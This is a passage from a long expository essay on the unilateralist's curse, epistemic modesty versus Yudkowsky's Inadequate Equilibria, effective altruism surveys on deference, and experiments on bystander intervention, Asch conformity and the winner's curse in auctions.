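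Bostrom and colleagues illustrated a similar idea with a deliberately silly rule. The tallest person able to act goes ahead if they think the project is good, and everybody else leaves it alone. However many people are involved, the chance of starting the project worth −1 falls back to 16 per cent, the same as if the tallest person were alone. Height has nothing to do with judgement, so the rule offers no protection if the tallest person has poor judgement. It works only because the decision no longer falls automatically to the most optimistic person. Bostrom and colleagues call this kind of remedy moral deference, which is a form of deference in action.

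A majority vote also removes the optimist's advantage and uses everyone's information. With five people and the same project, the chance of a wrong decision falls to about 3 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues suggest deferring to an institution that already decides such matters, or people can set one up if none exists. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where attendees agreed on guidelines for continuing.

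Voting raises the question of who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues first suggest the people able to act, who are usually easy to identify. But some people can't act because they judged the project harmful years ago and never developed the means, so a vote limited to those with the means leaves out many of the project's opponents. A vote open to everyone affected may include millions of people who don't know the relevant facts and can't safely be told them. A country that intends to go ahead whatever the result also has a weak claim to a vote, since it isn't giving anything up. Bostrom and colleagues leave these questions open.

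Smaller precautions help too. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* considers ten organisations that campaign on behalf of AI systems that might deserve moral concern. If each judges a difficult campaign idea correctly 90 per cent of the time, the chance that all ten reject a bad idea is about 35 per cent. If criticism from its own staff and then from outsiders cut each organisation's error rate from 10 to 3 per cent, that chance would rise to about 74 per cent. These error rates are invented, but they show that a modest improvement in individual judgement has a large effect when one mistake is enough for a bad idea to go ahead.

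Finding one other person who agrees is also a useful test. If the same ten organisations each needed a partner before acting, the bad campaign would go ahead only if two of them independently made the same mistake. The chance of that campaign would fall from 65 to 26 per cent, while a good campaign would still almost always have two supporters.

### The person who blocks

The same argument applies, with the signs reversed, to people who can stop something. If four people can each veto a project worth +1, and each does so whenever their estimate of its value is below zero, at least one of them will veto it 50 per cent of the time. The most pessimistic person therefore decides the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the Norse myth of Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld agreed to release if everything in the world wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, so he was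 not released.

Their modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes simply serve the national interest, but members often justify them by the common good. In 2011 the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would obstruct peace talks.

Under the principle of conformity, the only member of a committee who objects to a project should wonder whether the others know something, and the only supporter of a project should wonder why nobody else has started it. The principle therefore doesn't always favor inaction. Someone who feels heroically responsible for preventing a disaster may be in either position. A safety researcher who could halt a colleague's work with one complaint is as likely to be the group's pessimistic outlier as the colleague is to be its optimistic one. Which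 mistake is worse depends on which one the group can undo. A committee that wrongly rejects a project can usually reconsider it later, but the introduction of rabbits to Australia could not be reversed.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

The errors in the model are independent, but people in a close community read the same blogs, trust the same experts and talk to each other, so their errors will be partly the same. The next table shows five people deciding whether to do the project worth −1. In the middle row, half the variation in each person's error comes from a source that all five share.

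| Correlation between people's errors | Goes ahead if any one can act | Goes ahead by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 58% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 11% |
| 1 (identical) | 16% | 16% |

Shared errors weaken both the curse and the benefit of voting. If five people always make the same mistake, the most optimistic of them is no more optimistic than the rest, so the five are no more dangerous than one. Voting worked well with independent errors because four sounder judgements were likely to outvote one person's mistake. That is no longer likely when all five got their opinion from the same source.

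The same applies to anyone who counts supporters and objectors before acting. Ten independent objections to a plan are strong evidence against it, but ten people who object because they all read the same persuasive essay provide little more evidence than one. Approval can mislead in the same way, so a founder whose friends all love an idea has less evidence for it than it seems.

A commenter on *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, a LessWrong post discussed below, gave an example. Suppose 90 per cent of a population belong to one religion and follow one guru's view on some question. The other 10 per cent follow many different gurus, and all think the first guru is wrong. A simple count makes the first guru's followers the majority and the rest dangerous unilateralists, even though the rest have more independent opinions on their side. The commenter added that good forecasters become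 more confident when sources that usually disagree reach the same conclusion.

Watching what other people do creates such shared errors even if everyone is rational. *Rational Groupthink* (2014) is a mathematical study of people who each receive private information over time and can see one another's earlier choices. If one person has so far acted as though the answer to a question is "no", a second person will consider that answer more likely and tend to act the same way. Their errors then become correlated, and the whole group may keep making the wrong choice. In a community where nobody has yet acted, the inaction may therefore have come largely from people watching each other, even though it looks like a series of separate judgements.

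Shared errors are another reason to prefer deference in action to deference in belief. The commenter who described the guru advised, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is close to Bostrom and colleagues' own slogan. The commenter also saw that this is difficult in practice, because someone worried about the curse will want to discourage dissent in case it leads to action, and the group needs that dissent.

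### Do people act on their own estimate?

The curse also requires people to act on their uncorrected estimates. If they already make the correction, telling them about it would be unnecessary or even harmful. Auction experiments by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman give some evidence that people don't make it. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares the results with what fully rational buyers would bid. When buyers had to allow for the winner's curse, they bid 3.78 on average, while rational buyers would have bid about 3. In a version without the curse, the average bid was 2.03 and the rational bid was 2, so the buyers were not simply reckless but had failed to adjust for what they could infer from winning.

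Experience or high stakes may help. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a study that found firms in US federal auctions impressively rational about the winner's curse. It also cites laboratory juries whose individual members took into account the situations in which their vote would matter.

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments on unilateral decisions, with participants who included AI researchers, doctors, judges and elected policymakers. Participants usually acted alone too often, going ahead when the expected gain was small even though others might know more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, and this held them back when few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. This reluctance, which Harry's speech tells people to overcome, is a crude correction because fear of blame depends on how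 an outcome would look, while the proper adjustment depends on what can be inferred from other people's inaction.

### Daniel Ellsberg and the historical record

Bostrom and colleagues conceded that history does not obviously favour their principle, because much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks and dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Their main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought that doing so would be wrong. If Ellsberg had decided by imagining a vote among them, he would have kept quiet.

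One way out is to change the electorate. The American public had the most to gain from the leak but no means of carrying it out, and if Ellsberg had imagined a vote that included them, he might have won. This is reasonable, but it makes the principle much less definite. A person who can choose the voters can usually find a group that approves, and someone who already feels responsible for acting will be tempted to look for one.

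Another commenter on *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* gave a better answer, which is that the case doesn't fit the model. The model assumes that people want the same thing and differ only in their estimates. Many of the officials who kept the papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed, so their silence was poor evidence about the public good. In a community whose members joined because they share a goal, disagreement is more informative. The commenter therefore thought the curse was a stronger argument within effective altruism than in most of history, although people there also feel some pressure to assume that everyone else is acting in good faith.

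People who share goals can still differ in judgement and appetite for risk. Bostrom and colleagues assumed that a project is worth the same whoever carries it out, but *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* points out that this is seldom true. People with worse judgement are more likely both to start a bad project and to run it badly. People who enjoy risk will also start more than their share. Both differences make the curse more harmful than the simple formula suggests.

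The 2013 draft discussed history at greater length than the published version. In it, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg admitted that their principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, an implication they called embarrassing. They offered two explanations of how acting alone could have been good for humanity even if the curse is real. Perhaps humanity was lucky, and its repeated bets on new ideas amounted to one large bet on science that happened to succeed. Or perhaps past societies were so hostile to dissent that the curse usefully offset that hostility.

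These explanations have different implications. If it was luck, people should adopt the principle now. If the curse was offsetting too much conformity, removing the curse would help only where people no longer conform too much. The draft compared correcting only one of the two biases to wearing a new boot on one foot and an old moccasin on the other. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that science, at least, now rewards originality enough for the curse to matter more than it did in Galileo's day. Others think ordinary conformity may already provide all the restraint the principle requires. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* raises this possibility but doesn't settle it.

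Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, treated the concession about history as the main point. He complained that people on LessWrong mention the curse to stop somebody from doing something. He argued that dissenters are already held back by punishment, loss of funding, loyalty to their friends and, most of all, the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything, and that a general principle of conformity would add one more obstacle. He listed Schindler and Petrov, along with Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands. He concluded that people who want to prevent an action should give arguments about the specific harm it would do.

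Hornbein's list is weaker evidence than it looks. The people who opposed Schindler and Tubman did not share their goals, so the principle of conformity would not have told either of them to defer. The list also includes only successes, and neither Hornbein nor Bostrom and colleagues have counted the failures. Semmelweis is a better example for Hornbein, because other doctors also wanted their patients to live, but a doctor can try hand-washing on one ward and stop if it doesn't work.

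Hornbein accepted that weapons technology calls for particular caution, but thought that people already understand its dangers and that well-meaning individuals are at most a small part of the problem. The *Progressive* magazine is a counterexample. In 1979 its staff worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which probably only four governments had known until then. They thought that weakening nuclear secrecy was worthwhile even if it helped other countries build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues consider it too early to say whether the staff were wrong. Either way, the staff were idealists acting alone, and nobody could withdraw the information afterwards.

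Several commenters made similar arguments in reply to Hornbein. One wrote that unilateral action might be good "until it suddenly isn't", because new inventions could end human history or secure its future, while earlier ones mostly changed when things happened. If one person had not invented the machine gun, somebody else soon would have. Another commenter replied that people in every age could have said this about their own time, and that people have always feared new technology. Humanity's past survival is limited evidence, though, because no one would be left to record its extinction.

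Hornbein is still right to demand specific arguments. Being in a unilateralist situation is a reason to find out what other people know and to set a higher threshold for acting, but it doesn't show that the project is harmful. Someone who says "this is a unilateralist situation" to end a discussion is preventing the exchange of reasons that Bostrom and colleagues recommend as a first step.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument and asked where it matters in practice. He thought institutions often deal with the curse before individuals need to. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because later trials exist to catch them. Most entrepreneurs are probably wrong about their ideas, but society benefits from their trying, and a failed business mainly costs the people who chose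 to back it. In such cases a person can act on a hopeful estimate because other people will check it.

Armstrong thought the curse matters most where those checks are missing. He named extremely rare disasters, for which societies prepare badly; areas with weak regulation; and new technologies that nobody has yet learned to regulate. When chemists put lead in petrol in the 1920s, no government was equipped to stop them, so they should have been much more careful. A large technology company that can release a product to huge numbers of people at once is in a similar position. It should not rely on its own first estimate, though it may still decide to go ahead. Armstrong wrote that future artificial intelligence, unlike the AI of 2016, belonged in all of these categories.

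## Deferring to other people's beliefs

People who follow the principle of conformity comply with their group but may still think it is wrong. In 2017, rationalists and effective altruists argued about whether they should also come to believe what the group believes. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Gregory Lewis, 2017) argued that they nearly always should, because your own conviction deserves no more weight than that of any other equally informed person. Yudkowsky attacked this sort of advice in *Inadequate Equilibria*, a short book he was then publishing about when to expect institutions to fail.

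Lewis's strong version of modesty was only part of what Yudkowsky was criticising. Yudkowsky also objected to the milder and more common habit of dropping an idea on the assumption that somebody better qualified would already have tried it. When Lewis posted his essay on LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus, a commenter worried that readers would think the strong version was all Yudkowsky was criticising.

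### The case for modesty

Lewis imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. They argue about one tree until each knows all the other's reasons. Adam still thinks it is 80 per cent likely to be an oak, and Beatrice 40 per cent. A bystander who knows only their estimates and how reliable they are would say 60 per cent. Over thousands of such disagreements, the bystander would make smaller errors than someone who always sided with Adam or always with Beatrice. Adam knows what the bystander knows, so he should say 60 per cent too. He can't appeal to the shape of the leaves, because he already used that to reach 80 per cent and would be counting it twice.

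The benefit grows with the number of people. If ten people are equally good at estimating something and their errors are independent, the average of their estimates is about three times as accurate as one person's. Experts deserve even more weight. Lewis compares an amateur's judgement to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, because the sundial adds almost nothing once you have read the clock.

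People often reply that the experts are biased. Lewis would ask them, "How are you better?" An amateur economist may have the same political biases as the professionals and know less. Someone who finds an argument the experts seem to have missed can show it to them. If few of them change their minds, the argument was probably weaker than it looked.

Modesty is hard to apply when it is unclear who the experts are. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have said that nobody could build a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones. Physicists on the Manhattan Project would have disagreed. You need to understand something about the question to choose the physicists, so you still have to use your own judgement. Lewis concedes much of this. He also concedes that most philosophers who study disagreement reject a view as strong as his, so a modest person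 should apparently give up modesty. He responds by exempting modesty from its own rule, which he admits is inelegant.

### One person against ten

Suppose a grantmaker thinks a project has an 80 per cent chance of working, and ten equally informed colleagues each put it at 30 per cent. Counting everyone equally, as Lewis recommends, would lower her estimate to about 35 per cent. But the right estimate depends on how her colleagues reached theirs.

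| How the ten colleagues reached 30% | What she should believe |
|---|---|
| Each separately weighed the same evidence as she did | About 35% |
| Nine of them copied the tenth | About 55% |
| Everyone started at 50%, then found separate evidence | Under 0.1% |
| Everyone started at 10%, then found separate evidence | Over 99.9% |

The last two rows extend a point a commenter made under Joey's post on deference. Two people start by giving a claim a 14 per cent chance. One finds evidence that raises her estimate to 67 per cent, and the other finds entirely separate evidence that raises his to 33 per cent. Because both found evidence in favour, together they should be about 86 per cent confident, rather than the 50 per cent that averaging would give. In the same way, ten colleagues' estimates of 30 per cent count against the project if the colleagues started at 50 per cent, but in its favour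 if they started at 10.

Real colleagues have usually seen much of the same evidence, so the extreme figures will be rare. Still, the grantmaker can't tell from the number of objectors which row she is in, so she has to ask them what they know. She may also pay for a small trial even if she believes the project will probably fail. Lewis gives similar advice to people whose unconventional ideas turn out right more often than chance would predict, but less than half the time. They should investigate the ideas further and rely on the consensus in the meantime.

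### Mistakes that nobody gains by correcting

Yudkowsky looks at incentives to decide when to defer. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the first chapter of his book, he defers completely to the stock market about short-term share prices. Thousands of skilled people look for errors in them, and anyone who finds one can make a fortune by trading on it, which also corrects the price. But from reading economists' blogs, he believed that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money and costing the country trillions of dollars. Outsiders who noticed the mistake couldn't correct it, and the bank's governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, so the mistake could last for years even though many clever people knew about it.

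This is a good reason not to treat every body of experts like a market, but it shows only that a mistake could persist. An outsider still needs evidence that the experts made one. Yudkowsky's evidence was that a new governor began creating money on a huge scale, and the economy then grew by 2.3 per cent after a period of decline. *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, by Matthew Barnett, replied that Yudkowsky had made an error that undermined a key point of the book. According to a LessWrong reviewer's summary, Barnett thought the new policy was less starkly beneficial than Yudkowsky had claimed, but did not call the policy a mistake. Scott Sumner, one of the bloggers Yudkowsky had relied on, answered that Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong. Sumner thought that unemployment and share prices still suggested the policy had helped.

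Yudkowsky was also less alone in criticising the bank than the story suggests. He acknowledges that Nobel laureates had criticised it too, so a follower of Lewis could have reached the same conclusion by deferring to them.

Yudkowsky had no such allies when he bought LED bulbs to treat his partner's winter depression. He eventually put 130 of them in their home for about $600, although he could find no study that had tested the idea. Her symptoms mostly went away in the first winter. *The Role of Water-Soluble Vitamins and Vitamin D in Prevention and Treatment*, a medical review, describes a later trial of a similar idea with 62 people. On average, six hours a day in a brightly lit room at home worked about as well as the standard treatment, half an hour a day at a light box. The brighter room might still help people for whom a light box fails. Yudkowsky had little reason to settle that question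 before trying the bulbs, since he was risking only about $600.

His method is easy to abuse, as he acknowledges in a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*. He warns that a sloppy thinker can dismiss any physicist as part of a broken academic system, and he writes that finding failure wherever you look is "the same as being blind".

Yudkowsky does defer to individuals who have earned it. He once spent two months on a script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs, the money and effort they can't get back. His colleague Anna Salamon heard his reasons but still thought they should try improvising a session. The script failed, and afterwards he hesitated to disagree with her. When they disagreed, he had the more impressive record as a teacher of rationality, so trusting the better track record would have meant siding with him.

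### Asking for a hero licence

In *Hero Licensing*, Yudkowsky (2017) imagines a conversation from 2010, when he was starting *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. He tells Pat Modesto, who knows Harry Potter fan fiction well, that he sees a 10 per cent chance of a success as extreme as writing the most-reviewed of more than 500,000 such stories. Pat thinks even 0.1 per cent is generous, because Yudkowsky has never written Harry Potter fan fiction, hasn't read all the original books and can't name any awards in the field. Yudkowsky replies that Pat is "demanding to see my hero license", meaning proof of the high standing Pat thinks he needs before attempting something impressive.

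Pat backs up the figure with a calculation. Perhaps 1 per cent of the stories are serious competition, and Yudkowsky might reach the top tenth of those. That gives him a 1 in 500 chance of being the best on the site, and counting other sites reduces it to 1 in 1,000. Yudkowsky's best reply is that he has read the most admired stories and can judge their quality directly, so knowing how many competitors there are adds little. Pat's method also implies that about a thousand other stories are as good as the one Yudkowsky will write, which Yudkowsky considers plainly false.

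He thinks people like Pat object because most people feel that you need a certain status before you may reach for a higher one, and that they invent reasons why an upstart must fail. Another critic in the dialogue, Maude Stevens, doubts that he could contribute to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If it were important, she says, others would be working on it. When she hears that hardly anyone is, she supposes that funders have studied the problem and decided to wait. Yudkowsky asks where their analyses are. Funders lose nothing by neglecting an important problem, so none of them may have looked.

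That is a strong answer to Maude, but the story's success doesn't refute Pat. Yudkowsky wrote most of the dialogue, including Pat's lines, in 2014, after the story had become famous. Success was a hundred times as likely if the true chance was 10 per cent than if it was 0.1 per cent, so it would be strong evidence for the higher estimate if he had recorded his forecast in 2010. But people whose ambitious stories found no readers seldom write dialogues about them. A bad motive also doesn't make Pat's estimate wrong, since someone who resents outsiders may still know how often newcomers fail.

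Pat could have kept the lower estimate and still encouraged him to write the story, since he was writing it quickly in his spare time. An overconfident novelist mostly wastes his own time, so he has less reason to listen to Pat than someone about to publish a dangerous discovery does.

### Deference inside effective altruism

Lewis thought that rationalists and effective altruists were too confident when they disagreed with outside experts and too deferential to a few "thought leaders" in their own communities. As a result, he thought, they ended up "centralizing on one particular eccentric and overconfident view".

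Joey, who complained in 2022 that committed members were adopting causes and careers without checking them, proposed that people defer less as they learn more. He thinks a newcomer who has read one book and gives a tenth of his income to charities recommended by GiveWell is choosing well. In another of his examples, Sally has led a student group, works for an effective altruist organisation and knows of projects that few others have noticed. She spends dozens of hours investigating them. But she assumes that the managers of the community's standing funds know more, so she divides her donation equally between the funds, and the community loses the benefit of what she found out.

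Joey also distinguished questions of fact from questions of value. GiveWell's staff know far more than most donors about preventing malaria, but they are much less sure how to weigh a higher income against a life saved, so donors have less reason to defer to them on the second question. One commenter thought there was also less reason to defer on much of effective altruism, because it relies on moral philosophy and long-range predictions, where experts have only a small advantage over a clever student. The commenter therefore found it suspicious that so many members had become longtermists.

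Stefan Schubert replied to Joey's post that many effective altruists would do better to defer more. He thinks people in general rate their own opinions far too highly, and that effective altruists have only partly corrected this. On the EA Forum he often saw people criticise long-standing practices without considering that others had thought about them for much longer. Asked for examples, he said he couldn't demonstrate that anyone had deferred too little, because readers would judge each case by which causes they thought best.

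Joey replied with examples of organisations that had gone ahead against the advice of more experienced people and seemed to be doing enormous good, including Charity Entrepreneurship and FTX. When FTX collapsed five months later, in November, what had looked in June like a successful decision to ignore advice became a warning against doing so. A few examples therefore can't settle whether people should defer more or less.

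It is also unclear whether effective altruists defer more than other people. Another commenter suspected that they were only more open about it. In this commenter's experience, law students and graduate students just said "I think X", often without knowing where they had got the idea.

### How ten opinions become one

Deference can also make a group's opinion less reliable. In Lewis's example, Adam says 80 per cent. Beatrice privately thinks 40, but takes account of Adam's answer and says 60. Charlie also thinks 40, but averages this with the two figures he has heard and says 60 as well. Their private opinions average 53 per cent, but a listener who averages their stated answers will get 67, because Adam's opinion influenced all three.

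A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* simulated a crowd guessing the weight of a cow, in which each person in turn announces a mixture of the average guess so far and their own observation. The more weight people give to the crowd, the more slowly its average approaches the truth. If ten people each give earlier guesses 90 per cent of the weight, the first speaker's observation makes up 82 per cent of the final average, which is about as accurate as the average of one and a half independent guesses. If they give earlier guesses half the weight, the final average is about as accurate as that of nearly six independent guesses.

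Each person may improve their own guess by listening to the others, but the guess they then announce contains less new information. Lewis therefore recommends telling other people how the evidence looks to you, but making your own decisions using an estimate that takes their views into account. He quotes Sumner, the blogger whom Yudkowsky trusted over the Bank of Japan. Sumner argues for his own economic theory, but thinks that if he became dictator he should carry out the policy most economists favour.

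Keeping two figures works less well when people's private impressions have a common source. Joey points out that organisations hire people who already share certain assumptions. A hundred staff may spend years on a question without anyone testing those assumptions, and outsiders who judge by the hours spent will overestimate how carefully the organisation has checked its answer.

### Surveys of trust and deference

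Several surveys between 2022 and 2024 asked effective altruists about their leaders and central organisations. The earliest, Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, covers the weeks after FTX collapsed. In 2023, the organisers of a meeting for people who run and fund the movement sent invitees an anonymous questionnaire. Another community survey ran from 11 December 2023 to 3 January 2024.

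| Date | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 1,312 community members | Have you lost substantial trust in public figures or leaders, leaving aside FTX's own staff? | 31% yes |
| December 2022 | The same | Has the crisis given you concerns about the central organisations? | 58% agreed |
| December 2022 | The same | Has it given you concerns about those organisations' leaders? | 48% agreed |
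| 2023 | 23 invitees | How far do your organisation's priorities end up deferring to Open Philanthropy? (1 = not at all, 7 = totally) | Average 4.4 |
| 2023 | The same | How far do they defer to the Centre for Effective Altruism? | Average 2.1 |
| December 2023 to January 2024 | 398 community members | Does effective altruism have a vacuum of leadership? | 41% agreed, 22% disagreed |

Most people in the Rethink Priorities survey still tended to trust the central organisations. They had the most trust in Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, followed by 80,000 Hours and then the Centre for Effective Altruism. Only 25 per cent said the crisis had given them concerns about effective altruism's principles. The most involved members worried less than others about the principles but more about the organisations and their leaders, perhaps because they knew those organisations and leaders better.

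A year later, trust in Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism had fallen slightly further. The result on leadership is less striking than it looks, since the most common answer was neither to agree nor to disagree. One of the survey's authors gave this result little weight because he worried that the statement was somewhat leading and that people unhappy with the community in general would tend to agree with it.

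The 4.4 for Open Philanthropy is hard to interpret for a different reason. An organisation may adopt a funder's priorities because its staff find them convincing or because it needs the grant, and the question didn't separate the two. Three of the 41 people who answered a longer questionnaire before the same meeting listed too much reliance on Open Philanthropy among the mistakes the community might be making. The 4.4 is also an average of only 23 people's answers, which varied widely.

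Community surveys also miss many people who have left, and they measure reported trust rather than behavior. To measure deference directly, researchers would have to check whether people change their plans when 80,000 Hours changes its recommendations.

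## Experiments on bystanders and conformity

Whether a norm of restraint would help a community depends on how much its members already hold back. They need the principle of conformity if they trust their own estimates too much, but if they leave too much to other people, the principle will add to the problem and Harry's speech is good advice. People often misjudge how much others influence them, so asking them is not enough. Psychologists and economists have instead varied how many other people are present, or what those people say, and observed how participants acted.

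### A seizure over the intercom

The murder of Kitty Genovese in New York prompted Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). The *New York Times* had reported that 38 people watched the attack and none called the police. Later researchers questioned that account, but it led Darley and Latané to hypothesize that each person may be less likely to help when others are present, because the bystanders share the responsibility and the blame, and because somebody else may already have acted.

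To test this, Darley and Latané had students sit alone in separate rooms and discuss college life over an intercom. Only one microphone worked at a time, so nobody could find out what the others were doing. All the other voices were recordings, including that of a man who had said he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he stammered, begged for help, choked and went silent. Darley and Latané timed how long each student took to leave the room and reach the corridor, where an assistant was sitting. Their main comparison involved 52 women.

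| Listeners, including the participant | Participants who reported the seizure before the man went silent | Average response time | Chance that at least one listener would have reported it by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses the same formula as the unilateralist's curse, and its figures are almost equal. Five people need a chance of about 32 per cent each to be as likely to send help as one person with an 85 per cent chance. The women who believed that four others were listening had a 31 per cent chance. Some of this match must be luck, since only 13 women were in that condition. The match also holds only for the moment when the man went silent. After 45 seconds, a lone listener had about a 50 per cent chance of having helped, while nobody in the largest groups had helped yet.

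Bostrom and colleagues argue that people should be less willing to act when more people could act. These students behaved that way without being told to, and were slow to help a man who was choking. But such caution suits projects of doubtful value, and helping him was clearly worthwhile.

The students who stayed in their rooms still cared about the man. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and asked the experimenter whether he was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still undecided about helping when the experiment ended. Students in the larger groups said that the presence of others had not affected them. Students' scores on a questionnaire about social responsibility did not predict who would help, which casts some doubt on trying to change behaviour by making people feel more responsible in general. Darley and Latané were more hopeful about teaching people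 how a group can make them hesitate, and Harry's speech could remind them of this.

The students only had to tell someone, as Hermione proposed to do about the bullies, so the experiment measured whether people take that first step. It did not test what they would have done if the assistant had failed to act, which is when heroic responsibility starts to require more than role responsibility.

### Street fights on camera

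Half a century later, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied 219 surveillance recordings of public arguments and fights in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town for *Would I be Helped?* (2019). At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of them, for example by pulling an aggressor away or comforting a victim. They found no significant difference between the cities, although people consider central Cape Town much less safe.

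An average clip had 16 bystanders, of whom about four intervened. Although most bystanders did nothing, the victim could usually expect help. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds of an intervention by 1.1. At that rate, ten more bystanders would raise an 80 per cent chance of help to about 91 per cent.

A larger crowd can be more likely to produce at least one helper even if each person in it is less willing to help. If four people each have a 33 per cent chance of intervening, there is an 80 per cent chance that at least one will. With fourteen people at 16 per cent each, the chance rises to 91 per cent. Philpot and colleagues did not measure whether individuals hold back in larger crowds, so their result doesn't contradict Darley and Latané's. The settings also differed, since people in a street can see whether anyone else has stepped in.

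The 90.9 per cent figure may be somewhat high, because a single calming gesture counted as an intervention. On the other hand, the recordings had no sound, so the figure leaves out anyone who only shouted. Most of the cameras were near bars and shops, and the rate may differ elsewhere.

Individual hesitation matters less when one helper is enough, as when someone needs to call an ambulance. A neglected field of research needs many people, and if the share willing to join fell from 85 to 31 per cent, it would lose nearly two thirds of its recruits.

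### Agreeing with a wrong answer

People also give way to others on easy tasks that involve none of the fear or confusion of a seizure. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment in which groups of young men said which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People on their own get this wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. All but one of the men in each group were working for Asch, and they gave the same wrong answer aloud in 12 of the 18 rounds. The 123 real participants agreed with the wrong answers 36.8 per cent of the time, though about a quarter of them never did.

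Some who gave way to the majority deferred in belief, quickly deciding that they must be wrong. Others deferred only in action, going along even though they suspected that the majority were just following the first speaker or had been fooled by an optical illusion. All those who gave way underestimated how often they had done so. Some participants came to believe the majority but kept reporting what they saw because they felt obliged to. Gregory Lewis recommends much the same practice in his defence of epistemic modesty, and it gives the group an independent observation.

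Participants made errors 3.6 per cent of the time with one opponent, 13.6 per cent with two and 31.8 per cent with three. Adding more opponents, up to 15, made little further difference. Fifteen independent observations should be far more persuasive than three, so participants may have mainly wanted to avoid standing alone. But if they thought the others were copying each other, additional opponents would also have given them little extra evidence.

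A single ally who gave the right answers cut errors to a quarter of their usual level. When the ally joined the majority after six rounds, errors rose to about what they were without an ally. Errors fell to 9 per cent even when the dissenter chose a worse line than the majority did, so some of the benefit came from breaking the group's unanimity.

Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with 202 students in Bern for *The power of social influence* (2023). The students gave wrong answers 33 per cent of the time when unpaid and 25 per cent of the time when they earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer. Many earlier replications found a weaker effect, and an analysis of 44 of them put the average error rate without such payments at 25 per cent.

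Franzen and Mader also asked about politics. When the rest of the group said that trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of participants agreed, compared with 29 per cent when the group said the opposite. Over five such questions the average difference was 38 percentage points. Because this figure compares groups pushing in opposite directions, each may have moved opinions by only about half as much, so the figure is not directly comparable with the similar one for lines. The questions were also general, and the students may rarely have thought about them.

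### Groups that become bolder or more cautious

In the early 1960s, psychologists noticed that people often favour a riskier option in a group than they would alone. One explanation was that sharing responsibility made them bolder. Later researchers also found many shifts towards caution, which shared responsibility doesn't explain.

Economists in Amsterdam tested two other explanations with 280 people in groups of five. Each person first chose alone between safe and risky gambles, such as a certain €7 or a 20 per cent chance of €35. When they chose again, some had learned what most of their group had preferred, and some faced a default that would take effect 60 per cent of the time whatever they chose, much as a group can outvote one member. People should move towards the default if having little influence changes how they judge risks, and towards the majority if they want to conform.

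When these predictions conflicted, participants moved towards the majority in 36 per cent of the possible cases and towards the default in 23 per cent. The majority's influence was about twice as strong when a participant's choice could also determine what the others won. Overall, shifts towards risk and towards caution were about equally common. On this evidence, groups have no general bias towards either, and their members move towards what most of them already prefer. A norm of conformity would then strengthen whichever attitude to risk most of a community already held.

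Another laboratory trial, with 240 students, tested whether conformity improves a group's decisions. In each of 100 rounds, participants chose one of two buttons and either won seven points or lost five. One button won 90 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent. After round 60, without warning, the better button began to win only half the time. Some students played alone and others voted in groups of three. In half the groups, anyone in the minority also lost two points, while members of the majority gained one.

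Before the change, the groups that penalised dissent chose the better button 79 per cent of the time, the best result of any condition, though their lead could have been chance. After the change they chose correctly only 37 per cent of the time, the worst result. Someone in the minority just after the change was right more than 60 per cent of the time. Members of the ordinary groups began to care less about being outvoted, but members of the groups that penalised dissent did not. The difference had faded by the last ten rounds, so conformity delayed learning by 30 rounds but did not prevent it. A delay like this matters more when a group is about to do something irreversible.

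### Bidding for a jar of coins

In auctions, people tend to make the opposite mistake and fail to allow for being the most optimistic bidder. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel and Levin, 2001) describes an early experiment in which business students bid for jars of coins and paper clips that were each worth $8. The students' average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. Although the students underestimated the jars' value on average, the winners overpaid because the most optimistic students set the price.

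Experience helped, but only in small groups. People who had taken part in an earlier experiment made an average profit of $4.32 per auction against two or three rivals, but lost an average of $0.54 against five or six. The winner's curse is stronger with more rivals, so they should have bid less, yet they bid more. Professional bidders from the construction industry also fell for the curse in the laboratory.

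Some remedies for the winner's curse resemble those for the unilateralist's curse. When Kagel and Levin announced the lowest private estimate to everyone in the larger groups, the price fell by an average of $1.79. Fully rational bidders would have raised it by about that much, so the announcement seems to have made overoptimistic bidders more cautious. This supports Bostrom and colleagues' advice to share information before acting.

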